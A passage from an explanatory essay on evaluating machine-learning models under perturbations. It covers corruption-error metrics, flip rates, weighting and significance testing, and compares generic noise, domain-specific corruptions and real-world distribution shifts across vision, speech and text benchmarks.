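relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The two forms can give conflicting results. The published scores for AlexNet and ResNet-50, which had clean error rates of 43.5% and 23.9%, imply roughly the following values under three perturbations.

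| Perturbation | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56% | 32% | 57% | 64% |
| Gaussian noise | 89% | 71% | 80% | 104% |
| JPEG compression | 61% | 47% | 77% | 133% |

Under compression, ResNet-50 makes 23% fewer errors than AlexNet, but it loses about a third more accuracy. Dividing by AlexNet's errors corrects for the difficulty of a perturbation but not for differences in clean accuracy. The relative form becomes very large if the baseline model loses almost no accuracy under a perturbation, because the denominator is then close to zero.

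The choice of baseline also affects rankings. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which would make the score a plain average of error rates. But dividing by AlexNet's errors weights the perturbations unequally. An extra percentage point of error counts about 1.6 times as much under brightness as under Gaussian noise, because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness. Suppose one model has error rates of 40% under brightness and 70% under noise, and another has 48% and 61%. The second model has the lower plain average (54.5% against 55%), but the first has the lower average after division by AlexNet's errors (about 75% against 77%).

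Some researchers use the name "mCE" for a different score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses it for the plain average error, with no baseline. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% by the original definition, but its plain average error is about 61%, so a reader who confused the two would see a large improvement where there was none. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both scores and warns that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) calls the relative form "rCE". Published scores can therefore be compared only if their papers state the formula, the baseline and the version of the data.

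### Flips, breaking points and worst cases

The label-flip probability is the share of predictions that change. It can't be smaller than the absolute drop in accuracy, so at least 18% of model A's predictions must have changed.

A model that always gives the same answer can score well on all of these measures. Suppose 95% of a hospital's scans show no tumour, and a model always outputs "no tumour". Its label-flip probability is 0, and its accuracy is 95% before and after any blur, so it retains 100% of that accuracy, but it will never find a tumour. DeepBench found a strong correlation between flips and accuracy in models whose outputs depended on their inputs, so that correlation doesn't rule out this failure. A tester can detect it by reporting accuracy separately for scans with and without a tumour.

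For gradually changing pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the one before it. With m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

FP = 1/(m(n − 1)) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ,ⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)]

summed over all sequences i and over frames j = 2 to n. For noise, whose frames do not build on one another, they compare each frame with the clean picture instead. Dividing FP by AlexNet's value gives the flip rate.

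Comparing each frame with the one before it detects different faults from comparing each frame with the first. In a sequence of 31 frames, a model that switches to a wrong answer at the second frame and keeps it flips only once in 30 comparisons between neighbours, but all 30 later answers differ from the first. A model that alternates between two answers flips at every step, but only half of its later answers differ from the first. Flickering answers would matter more in a video system that tracks a cyclist, while a lasting change would matter more for a single photograph sent to a clinic.

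Testers can also record the severity at which each prediction first breaks:

s*(x) = the smallest s for which f(T(x)) ≠ f(x) at severity s

This breaking point measures how much perturbation each input tolerates before the prediction fails. If a prediction has not broken by level 5, its breaking point is unknown. Recording it as 5 understates the model's robustness, and leaving out the photograph understates it further. The median is unaffected as long as more than half of the predictions break within the range tested. A prediction can also break at level 2 and recover at level 3, especially with an operator like elastic distortion, whose level 3 is milder than its level 2. Sorting the altered pictures by measured strength instead of level number removes some of these reversals.

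A worst-case score can be either the model's accuracy under the most harmful perturbation or the share of inputs it gets right under every perturbation. HELM uses the second measure for harmless edits to text. Neither score replaces an adversarial search. Suppose a model is right about every clean input, and ten perturbations each break a different 5% of its predictions. Its worst accuracy under any single perturbation is 95%, but it gets only 50% of the inputs right under all ten. Adding perturbations can lower the second score but never raise it, so that score is meaningful only with a fixed list.

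### Weighting by how often a perturbation occurs

A plain average gives a broken upload the same weight as a shaky hand, however common each is. Hendrycks and Dietterich include the real-world frequency of each perturbation in their definition of robustness, but their benchmark weights all fifteen equally. The following invented figures for the skin clinic show how much the weighting can matter.

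| Condition | Share of photographs | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 70% | 92% | 92% |
| Shaking hand | 20% | 76% | 86% |
| Dark room | 8% | 85% | 84% |
| Broken upload | 2% | 40% | 20% |

K averages 67% and L about 63% when the three perturbations are weighted equally. When each condition is weighted by how often it occurs, K scores 87.2% and L 88.7%. L would make fewer mistakes at this clinic, mainly because it performs better when hands shake.

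Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, apply this weighting to individual predictions. They ask how likely a prediction is to change, given the errors that could plausibly have affected that input. If p(δ) is the probability density of an error δ, the answer is

P(change) = ∫ 1[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] · p(δ) dδ

To estimate the probability that realistic errors change a model's prediction, a specialist first writes a program that generates such errors for the input. A temperature sensor, for example, may be less precise when it is hot. The tester then draws many errors, runs the model on each altered input and calculates the share of changed predictions. Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 errors per test point. When a model outputs a number instead of a class, they count only changes larger than a chosen threshold.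 Their printed formula has an extra denominator, which a probability doesn't need and their sampling procedure leaves out.

The method doesn't need correct labels. For example, an insurer that rejects a customer might want to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, and could send cases where small changes alter the decision to a human.

A common measure of adversarial robustness is the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. Scher and Trügler argue that this distance cannot replace the probability that a random error in the input changes the prediction. Suppose an input is a single number and its error follows a standard normal distribution. If the prediction changes only when the number rises by more than 1, the probability of a change is about 16%. If it also changes when the number falls by more than 1, the probability is 32%, although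 the nearest change is just as far away. If the number had to rise or fall by more than 1.2, the probability would be 23%, so this input would be less stable than the first one despite being farther from a change. In their tests on two small datasets, one of flowers and one of radar signals, the two measures ranked some predictions differently.

They consider their sampling method unsuitable for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. This seems too pessimistic if the goal is to estimate an overall probability. With 10,000 random draws and a true probability of 1%, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, however many pixels the image has. It is harder to describe realistic errors in a photograph and to find very rare failures. To simulate a shaking hand, the tester can sample the length and direction of the blur instead of changing each pixel separately.

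A rare perturbation can still be important. If a broken upload made a model classify every lesion as harmless, the clinic should report that result separately, because with a weight of 2% it would barely change the weighted average.

### How the list decides the ranking

When testers don't know how often each perturbation occurs in practice, they usually average over all the perturbations in the benchmark. This implicitly gives more weight to types of perturbation that the benchmark includes in several versions. ImageNet-C, for example, has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but only one change of brightness.

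Laugros and colleagues measured this redundancy by training one copy of a network with perturbation c₁ added to its training images, another with c₂, and a third on clean images only. Two perturbations overlap if training with each one also makes the network more robust to the other. The overlap score is 1 when training with each perturbation works as well against the other as training with that other perturbation itself, and 0 when neither helps. The different types of noise overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped considerably.

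They then split ImageNet-C into the eight perturbations that overlapped most (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven. The table gives the average corruption error (lower is better) of a standard ResNet-50 and of four versions trained to be more robust. The last two columns use perturbations from outside the benchmark, a coloured border around the picture and a square that hides part of it.

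| Model | Noise, blur, pixelation | Other seven | Border | Hidden square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT beats AugMix in the first group and loses to it in the second. Over all fifteen ImageNet-C perturbations, ANT scores better, with about 64 against 66 for AugMix (lower is better). If the list kept only one noise, one blur and pixelation from the first group alongside the seven perturbations in the second, and these three were typical of their group, AugMix would score very slightly better (65.3 against 65.6). DeepAugment has the best score in both groups but the worst on both new perturbations, where it makes more errors than the standard model.

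Text benchmarks have the same problem, since in Brittlebench a single edit often changed the models' ranking. One remedy is to group similar perturbations, average within each group and then average the groups. Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 candidate perturbations into six groups by their overlap. Across 21 models, the drops caused by two perturbations had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups, so the groups capture different weaknesses. But the tester still chooses the candidates and decides to weight the groups equally. Publishing the result for every perturbation lets readers apply their own weights.

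### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a tester ran models A and B on the same 1,000 perturbed inputs and got these counts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 650 | 70 |
| A wrong | 50 | 230 |

A is right 720 times and B 700 times, a difference of 2 points. If the tester had used separate samples for the two models, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2 ± 4 points. Because both models saw the same inputs, the 650 that both got right and the 230 that both got wrong say nothing about which model is better, and only the other 120 matter. With n inputs, of which b were right only for A and c only for B, the standard error of the difference is

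√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which here is about 1.1 points. The interval narrows to about 2 ± 2.1 points, so even the paired comparison doesn't quite settle which model is more accurate. With 4,000 inputs and the same proportions, it would be about 2 ± 1.1 points, and A's lead would be clear.

A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same altered files, because if the software draws new noise for each model, one may get easier inputs. Saving the files or fixing the random seed prevents this, and repeating the comparison with several other seeds shows how much the difference between the models varies. Language models also need repeated runs on the unaltered inputs, because their answers can vary even when the input stays the same.

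More seeds cannot make up for too few original inputs. A thousand photographs with 75 altered versions each give 75,000 predictions, but a photograph that is hard to recognise tends to be hard in most of its versions. Treating all the predictions as independent would therefore make the confidence interval far too narrow. Testers commonly use the bootstrap instead. They draw 1,000 photographs at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping all 75 versions of each one together, and recalculate the score. They repeat this several thousand times and use the range containing the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval. This also works for the absolute drop, mCE or any weighted average, provided each draw includes the clean versions and both models' answers.

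A tester who checks 75 conditions separately should also expect some false alarms. Even if two models were equally good in every condition, about four intervals would exclude zero by chance. Choosing the main score and its weights before running the test keeps the tester from presenting a chance result as the main finding.

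## What do domain-specific perturbations reveal that generic noise misses?

Adding a random value to every number in an input takes one line of code. It works on photographs, recordings and sensor readings, and testers don't need to consult a domain expert or measure real disturbances such as camera shake first. If a model's loss under such noise predicted its loss under blur, fog or echo, testers could skip most of the work of designing domain-specific perturbations. It might, because a model that relies on fragile details may fail whenever anything disturbs them, and a well-trained model tends to do better than a badly trained one under most conditions.

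### What independent noise lacks

Generic noise changes each pixel or sample independently of its neighbours, so a model can average much of it out. If each of k pixels has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error of their average has standard deviation σ/√k. With σ = 0.1 and a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, this is 0.1/8 ≈ 0.013. Averaging doesn't remove a shadow that darkens the whole patch by 0.1, because the average darkens by the same amount.

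Most real perturbations lie between these extremes, because they change neighbouring values in similar ways. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the error of the average is

σ · √(1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 and the same patch, the remaining error is about 0.071, more than five times the error that independent noise leaves. A network that has learned to average neighbouring pixels could therefore do well in a noise test and still fail on shadows.

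Realistic errors in audio and text also have structure that generic noise lacks. An echo consists of delayed copies of the speaker's own voice, which are harder to separate from speech than a steady hiss. Dictation errors usually produce real words, while random letter swaps seldom do. No model led in all six of DeepBench's application domains, but this is weaker evidence that domain-specific perturbations reveal more, since generic noise on the same images might have produced the same result.

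### A direct test on small networks

Hast and Lindevall's (2020) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Using elementary disturbances for testing of machine learning models*, examined whether generic tests predict the results of domain-specific ones. Their software converts any input into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with no record of which numbers are neighbouring pixels or which represent red, and then applies six disturbances. Three replace randomly chosen numbers with 0, with 1 or with random values. Two raise every number to some power, which lightens or darkens a picture, and the last fades the input into another one from the dataset.

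For each input that a network classifies correctly, the software searches for the breaking point, the level of disturbance at which the network starts to misclassify it. It tries a disturbance of 50%, moves to 25% or 75% depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. Ten steps narrow the range to less than 0.1%. The network's score for each type of disturbance is its average breaking point over 1,000 inputs.

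Hast and Lindevall trained 267 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and 480 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of short city sounds in ten classes. All the networks had two convolutional layers, but they differed in size and trained for between 200 and 8,000 steps. The two students then measured accuracy under perturbations specific to each data format. They applied a fisheye distortion to the images, hid parts of them behind coloured boxes, or tinted them. They compressed the audio to very low bit rates or played a second sound over it at one of two volumes.

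To find out what the generic tests added, they fitted two linear regressions for a perturbation. One predicted a network's accuracy from its clean accuracy alone, and the other also used the six breaking-point scores d₁ to d₆:

predicted accuracy = a + b · (clean accuracy) + c₁d₁ + … + c₆d₆

Clean accuracy predicted the fisheye results almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.978, and predicted the coloured-box results nearly as well, so the generic tests could add little. The range of training lengths probably explains much of this correlation, because a network trained for only 200 steps will be worse than the others at almost everything. The correlation could be far lower among fully trained networks with similar clean accuracy.

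The scores helped more with the colour tint, where they reduced the mean error of the prediction by about 15% and the mean squared error by 27%. But the most useful score came from lightening the picture, the "generic" perturbation most like a tint, since both change all the pixels together. The scores for randomly replaced pixels carried much less weight in the regression.

For audio, the scores helped most at 2 kilobits per second, where the mean squared error fell by 14.6%. At that bit rate, even people can find the sounds hard to identify. The networks averaged about 13% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes, so the regression was mostly predicting small differences between networks that could barely do the task. The scores helped least of all at 4 kilobits per second, although the perturbation is the same kind.

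Adding variables to a regression never worsens its fit to its own data, as Hast and Lindevall acknowledge. But six useless variables would reduce the squared error by only about 2% with 267 networks and 1% with 480, so this effect probably doesn't fully explain the gains of 27% and 14.6%. Predicting the performance of networks left out of the fit would have been a better test. Fitting the regression also requires already knowing the performance of many networks under the domain-specific perturbation, which, as Hast and Lindevall point out, defeats the purpose of a generic test.

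A high generic score isn't necessarily good, either. Higher scores for lightening and darkening went with better accuracy under the format-specific perturbations in audio but with worse accuracy in images. The units may explain part of the confusion, because the software seems to record the exponent used to lighten or darken the input. A smaller exponent lightens a picture more, so a low score for lightening would mean high tolerance. But this cannot explain why the direction differs between images and audio. The audio networks received features computed from the sound instead of the waveform, and the software perturbed these features. Raising them to a power probably doesn't correspond to anything that happens to a recording.

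### Did the regression only tell images from audio?

Hast and Lindevall also normalised each network's accuracies under the perturbations, added them up, and fitted one regression to the image and audio networks together. Leaving out the generic scores made the mean squared error about 12.8 times as large. In the regressions on images alone, leaving them out had made the error only about 1.4 times as large for the colour tint, and in those on audio alone, at most about 1.2 times as large.

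Such a jump could occur even if the scores contained no information about robustness. Suppose the image networks have totals near 1.0 and the audio networks have totals near 2.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that clean accuracy is similar in both groups. A regression on clean accuracy alone predicts about 1.5 for every network, with a mean squared error of about 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. If the regression also includes any variable that differs between images and audio, such as input length, it can predict 1.0 for one group and 2.0 for the other. The error then falls to 0.1² = 0.01, which is 26 times smaller, but the regression still doesn't show which of two image networks is more robust.

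The breaking-point scores could easily be indicating whether a network handles audio or images, since photographs and sound features probably break at quite different levels. The totals may also differ because Hast and Lindevall measured three accuracies for each image network and five for each audio network. Adding a variable to the clean-accuracy regression that is 1 for audio and 0 for images would show how much of the gain remains. They did not do this, but they published their raw results, so others could.

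Their last experiment supports the suspicion. They used the regressions to predict whether each network would do better than the next one on the list. Predictions from clean accuracy alone were right slightly more often than predictions that also used the generic scores. Most neighbours on the list presumably handle the same kind of data, so knowing whether a network handles images or audio would not help to choose between them. A buyer usually faces the same choice between two models for one task, and the generic tests did not help with it here.

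### The frequency explanation

Work on image frequencies offers a reason why noise predicts some failures and misses others. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and form its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves form edges and grain. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, took the change that a perturbation C makes to a picture X and calculated how much of its energy lies in the high frequencies:

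high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared values. Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, whereas fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across an image's frequency components, so the lowest frequencies receive very little. A 32 × 32 pixel image has 1,024 components, and the nine lowest receive less than 1% of the energy. A test with Gaussian noise therefore barely changes the low frequencies, which are the ones fog changes most.

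Yin and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on noisy images and one trained on adversarial perturbations. They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same energy, and recorded the errors. The normal network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise or adversarial perturbations made networks much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest ones. When they confined the noise to the nine lowest components, the normal network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

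The same trade-off appears with ordinary perturbations. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training improved resistance to noise but lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest contrast change. A developer who tested only with pixel noise would have seen the improvement and missed the 30-point loss. Laugros and colleagues later measured an overlap among kinds of noise, and a weaker one between noise and other damage to fine texture, which also fits the frequency explanation.

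Frequency alone does not explain how well a network copes with fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog, but the network did not cope well with the fog itself.

| Fog severity | Normal training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
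| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The network became less accurate at every severity, even though it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. One likely reason is that the noise adds light and dark patches regardless of what is in the image, whereas fog lightens dark areas more than bright ones and so reduces contrast. Matching the frequencies of a real perturbation is therefore not enough to imitate it.

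Later work confirms that low frequencies are the harder case. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that training on high-frequency changes also reduces accuracy on clean images considerably, and that it is less obvious how to make a model robust to fog, haze or contrast. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes a network that became much less sensitive across all frequencies after training with wave patterns of many frequencies. But the test used the same kind of wave patterns as the training, so given the fog-noise result, it is only modest evidence of robustness to real weather.

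### Mild distortions and severe noise in newer models

Those experiments used small pictures and older networks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven vision-language models with 49 perturbations. It applied 42 of them at three severities and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, only once, for a total of 133 conditions. Few of these perturbations belong to a particular application domain, so the benchmark is better for comparing structured changes with independent noise than for comparing domains.

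The main results cover nine models on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a test of visual perception and reasoning. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points on average, so the models relied on them. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for two model families.

| Perturbation | Qwen3-VL, mild | Qwen3-VL, severe | InternVL3.5, mild | InternVL3.5, severe |
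|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample") | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Frosted glass | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Photon noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Mild frosted glass, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and blurs them slightly, lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points. Reducing the brightness to a tenth lowered them by only 1.6, although a person would find the dark picture far more damaged. Saxena and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models divide an image into small patches. Shuffling or stretching the pixels may produce patches unlike those in training, while darkening leaves the shapes intact.

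Noise can still do harm, and severe photon noise lowered the scores of Gemma 3 and the InternVL models by 12 to 13 points. The severity labels also make different kinds of noise hard to compare. If the setting for photon noise is the number of photons at full brightness, as in the usual formula, the *mild* version uses 25 photons and gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of √(0.5/25) ≈ 0.14, while the severe Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The mild photon noise would then be stronger than the severe Gaussian noise, at least in the brighter half of the picture.

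Some of the largest losses may come less from fragile vision than from missing or changed information. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so a loss of 30 points is surprising unless the software cropped the enlarged picture to its original size. In that case, a sixfold enlargement would leave only 1/36 of the scene, and nobody could answer a question about the rest. Flipping pictures from left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points and inverting their colours lowered it by 10.1, but the answer key stayed the same. A model that is asked which object is on the left, or what colour a car is, should change its answer after such an edit.

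Severe frosted-glass blur did less harm than the mild version in both families. This result is harder to dismiss, because the mild version leaves the scene easy to recognise. The stronger blur may smooth over the jagged edges that the shuffling creates. If so, misplaced fine detail confuses these models more than missing detail does. About 30% of the severity curves on MMBench did not rise steadily. The share was 56% on MMMU-Pro, a harder test, but the sample was only 532 questions and many losses were tiny, so a few changed answers could reverse the order of two severity levels.

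### Can noise alone pick the best model?

The same benchmark contains evidence in favour of generic noise. Saxena and colleagues calculated the mean corruption error for each category of perturbation, with Gemma 3 as the baseline at 100. Their noise category contains four kinds of random pixel noise, and their geometric category contains rotations, distortions and changes of perspective. Lower scores are better, except for clean accuracy.

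| Model | Clean accuracy | Noise | Geometric | All 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 64 | 73 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 69 | 79 | 78 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 70 | 81 | 78 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 73 | 80 | 79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 80 | 85 | 81 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 86 | 91 | 92 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 94 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

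The nine models rank in the same order on the noise tests as on all 49 perturbations together. The order on the geometric perturbations differs only in that the two Molmo models swap places. Clean accuracy predicts the ranking slightly less well, since it puts InternVL3.5-8B third instead of sixth. Someone who only wanted to find the model with the fewest errors on this benchmark could have run just the four noise tests and saved most of the computing time.

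This agreement partly reflects the score, which counts all errors, including those a model already makes on clean pictures. Losses alone show less agreement. The Molmo models lost only 5.6 points under severe photon noise, less than half as much as Gemma or InternVL, but 33.5 points under severe enlargement, slightly more than any other family. A developer also could not tell from a noise score that a model loses a quarter of its accuracy when the picture is stretched.

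The result also doesn't carry over to speech. In Speech Robust Bench, Parakeet was slightly more robust than Whisper to white noise but much less robust to real room acoustics and echo. Nine vision-language models from four families are too few to show when noise will rank models correctly.

### Where generic noise is enough

Random noise is the right test when a model's real inputs will contain something similar, such as the grain in a dark photograph or the hiss of a cheap microphone. By the frequency argument, it can also serve as a rough first check for other damage to fine texture, but not a reliable one, since severe compression hardly affected the vision-language models, including those that photon noise harmed considerably.

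Generic noise can also reveal faults that aren't specific to a domain. In one of Hast and Lindevall's examples, a network for handwritten digits answered 2 or 3 in 86% of cases once enough random pixels had changed its answer. This shows the developer, without any knowledge of handwriting, which answers the network falls back on when the evidence disappears. If the classes were "harmless" and "see a doctor", the developer would want to know this.

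Before using noise as a substitute for more expensive domain-specific tests, a tester needs to check that the noise results predict the results of those tests. The tester could run both kinds of test on a dozen models for the same task, use some of the models to fit the prediction, and try it on the others. For the decision at hand, such as choosing between two models, the prediction would have to be better than one based on clean accuracy alone. For the skin clinic, noise might pass this check for pictures from dark rooms. It would be much less likely to pass for yellow lamps, which change the whole picture, or for interrupted uploads, which remove part of it.

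## Do results on perturbed data predict performance in real use?

Suppose the skin clinic blurs its test photographs to imitate a shaking hand, and its model's accuracy falls from 92% to 76%. The 76% could be a poor guide to what will happen with patients' own pictures, for three reasons. The simulated blur may differ from real camera shake. Patients may send pictures with problems that the test didn't include. And a wrong answer from the model may do no harm if a doctor also looks at the picture.

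### New photographs instead of altered ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were perturbations, including those in ImageNet-C. Others were new collections of unaltered images, such as ImageNetV2, which reproduces the original test set with new photographs.

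A model that does better on the old photographs usually does better on the new ones too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They took 78 models trained without any special robustness measures and fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones. A model's effective robustness is the difference from that prediction:

ρ(f) = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the old photographs)

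Suppose models that score 76% on the old photographs typically score 64% on the new ones. A model that scores 76% on the old photographs and 66% on the new ones then has an effective robustness of 2 points. A model that scores 80% and 68% has an effective robustness of zero if the curve predicts 68%. The same calculation works for perturbed photographs.

Models' effective robustness to perturbations was a poor predictor of their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. The correlation was only 0.24 for ordinary perturbations and −0.05 for adversarial ones. Training on much larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped with new photographs, but even in the best case it only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

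The low correlation could have causes other than poor simulation. Hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (the highest value among the more accurate models was 2.1 points), so there was little variation to predict. ImageNetV2 also consists of ordinary photographs that aren't especially blurred or foggy, so a model could handle real blur as well as simulated blur and still gain nothing there. The experiment is strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a general measure of robustness, but weak evidence about whether simulated blur resembles real blur. Taori and colleagues note that particular perturbations might still predict particular natural shifts.

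### Real blur and real weather

Hendrycks, one of ImageNet-C's two designers, replied with several colleagues in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They tested models on real blurry photographs. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), they collected 1,000 of these by searching the photo site Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, such as larger networks or more varied training images, also helped on these photographs.

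This is a fairer test of the simulation, because both sides of the comparison involve blur. But it covers only blur, and it shows which methods help, not how much accuracy a given model will lose. Larger networks also tend to be more accurate in general, so some of the agreement may have nothing to do with blur.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison for weather. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the Cityscapes dataset. They scored each model on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's perturbations at severity 3, and on ACDC, a dataset of similar scenes photographed in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models.

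| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 perturbations | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The fog and night results in Agnihotri and colleagues' own data are evidence against their conclusion, drawn from the 0.76, that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, perhaps because ImageNet-C's fog doesn't vary with the distance of objects. The result for night is even less surprising, since the brightness perturbation makes pictures lighter.

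An unknown part of the 0.76 average also reflects general model quality, because the researchers correlated raw scores without the correction for clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues had recommended. A model that is better at labelling streets overall will score higher on both the perturbed and the real data. This may not matter when choosing the best of several models, but it does matter when judging whether a particular training method will help in the snow.

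### Spoken, typed and translated questions

The clearest comparison of simulated and real errors comes from text. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) passed 1,190 questions about Wikipedia passages through a speech recogniser, a keyboard and a translation program. For each interface, it used a simulated version and one that involved people.

A synthesiser read the questions aloud for the simulated speech, and three people read them for the real speech. Google's recogniser transcribed both. For simulated typing, each word had a 25% chance of getting a letter from a neighbouring key. For real typing, three people copied the questions without seeing what they typed, so they couldn't correct it. For simulated translation, software translated the English questions into German and back. For the more realistic version, professional translators wrote the questions in other languages,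 and software translated them into English.

The table shows the word error rate of the altered questions and the F1 scores of two language models that answered them. F1 measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. On the original questions, BERT scored 84.7 and RoBERTa 84.4. The translation scores are for German.

| Interface | Version | Word error rate | BERT | RoBERTa |
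|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Simulated | 17% | 77.0 | 81.4 |
| Speech | Real | 31% | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Typing | Simulated | 24% | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| Typing | Real | 7% | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| Translation | Simulated | 29% | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Translation | Real | 43% | 80.0 | 82.1 |

The simulation produced too few speech-recognition errors and too many typos. The recogniser made about half as many errors on synthetic voices as on human speech because synthetic voices are clear. The typing operator altered more than three times as many words as real typists did, and Brittlebench's default typo rate is even higher.

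Speech was the most harmful interface for both models, but typing appeared to be the most harmful in the simulated results, so a developer who had only those results would have worked on the wrong problem. The same is true of the two older models that Ravichander and colleagues tested.

The simulated tests did rank the models correctly. BERT and RoBERTa were nearly equal on clean questions, but RoBERTa did better under all three kinds of simulated error and all three kinds of real error. The two older models also kept their ranks in every condition. Simulated tests can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how much performance a model loses and still show which model is better, at least among four models that differ as much as these.

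The "real" versions have limits too. People who copy a question don't make the mistakes that come from not knowing how to spell a name, and most people who type their own question can see and correct what they typed.

### Recordings and scans

Saini and colleagues' comparison with a real office is encouraging for simulated rooms, but the evidence for background noise is less direct. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) trained two speech models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations, adding a different kind of noise in each training run. Simulated environments worked about as well as recordings from 12 real ones. Gaussian noise was clearly worse, especially for Whisper, and pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, fell in between. This suggests that the simulated noise has much in common with the real noise, but noise that works well for training may not produce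 the same error rate in a test as real noise would.

Such comparisons seem scarce in medical imaging, although a hospital could make one quite easily. It could scan volunteers once lying still and once moving, add simulated movement to the still scans, and compare the model's losses on the scans with simulated and real movement. Scanning the same volunteers would remove most other differences between the two sets, and such differences are the main weakness of comparing Cityscapes with ACDC.

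### What the list leaves out

Even a perfect simulation covers only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate. Speech tests usually add one or two kinds of disturbance, but as *Mega-ASR* (2026) points out, a classroom or a vehicle routinely combines noise, distance, echo, obstacles and a poor microphone. Testers can imitate such combinations, but other changes are harder to define as a perturbation.

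*The Many Faces of Robustness* gives an example using photographs of shop fronts from Google Street View. A network trained on pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada had an error rate of 27.2% on new pictures of the same kind. The rate rose only to 28.6% on pictures from older cameras, but to 56.7% on pictures from France. French shops look different, and adding blur or noise to pictures of American shops doesn't reproduce that difference. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture and helps considerably on ImageNet-C, lowered the error rate on the French pictures by only about one percentage point.

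ImageNetV2 may be the most worrying case, because models lose accuracy on its photographs even though the photographs look ordinary. A tester can't design a perturbation to imitate the difference without knowing what it is.

### How a benchmark wears out

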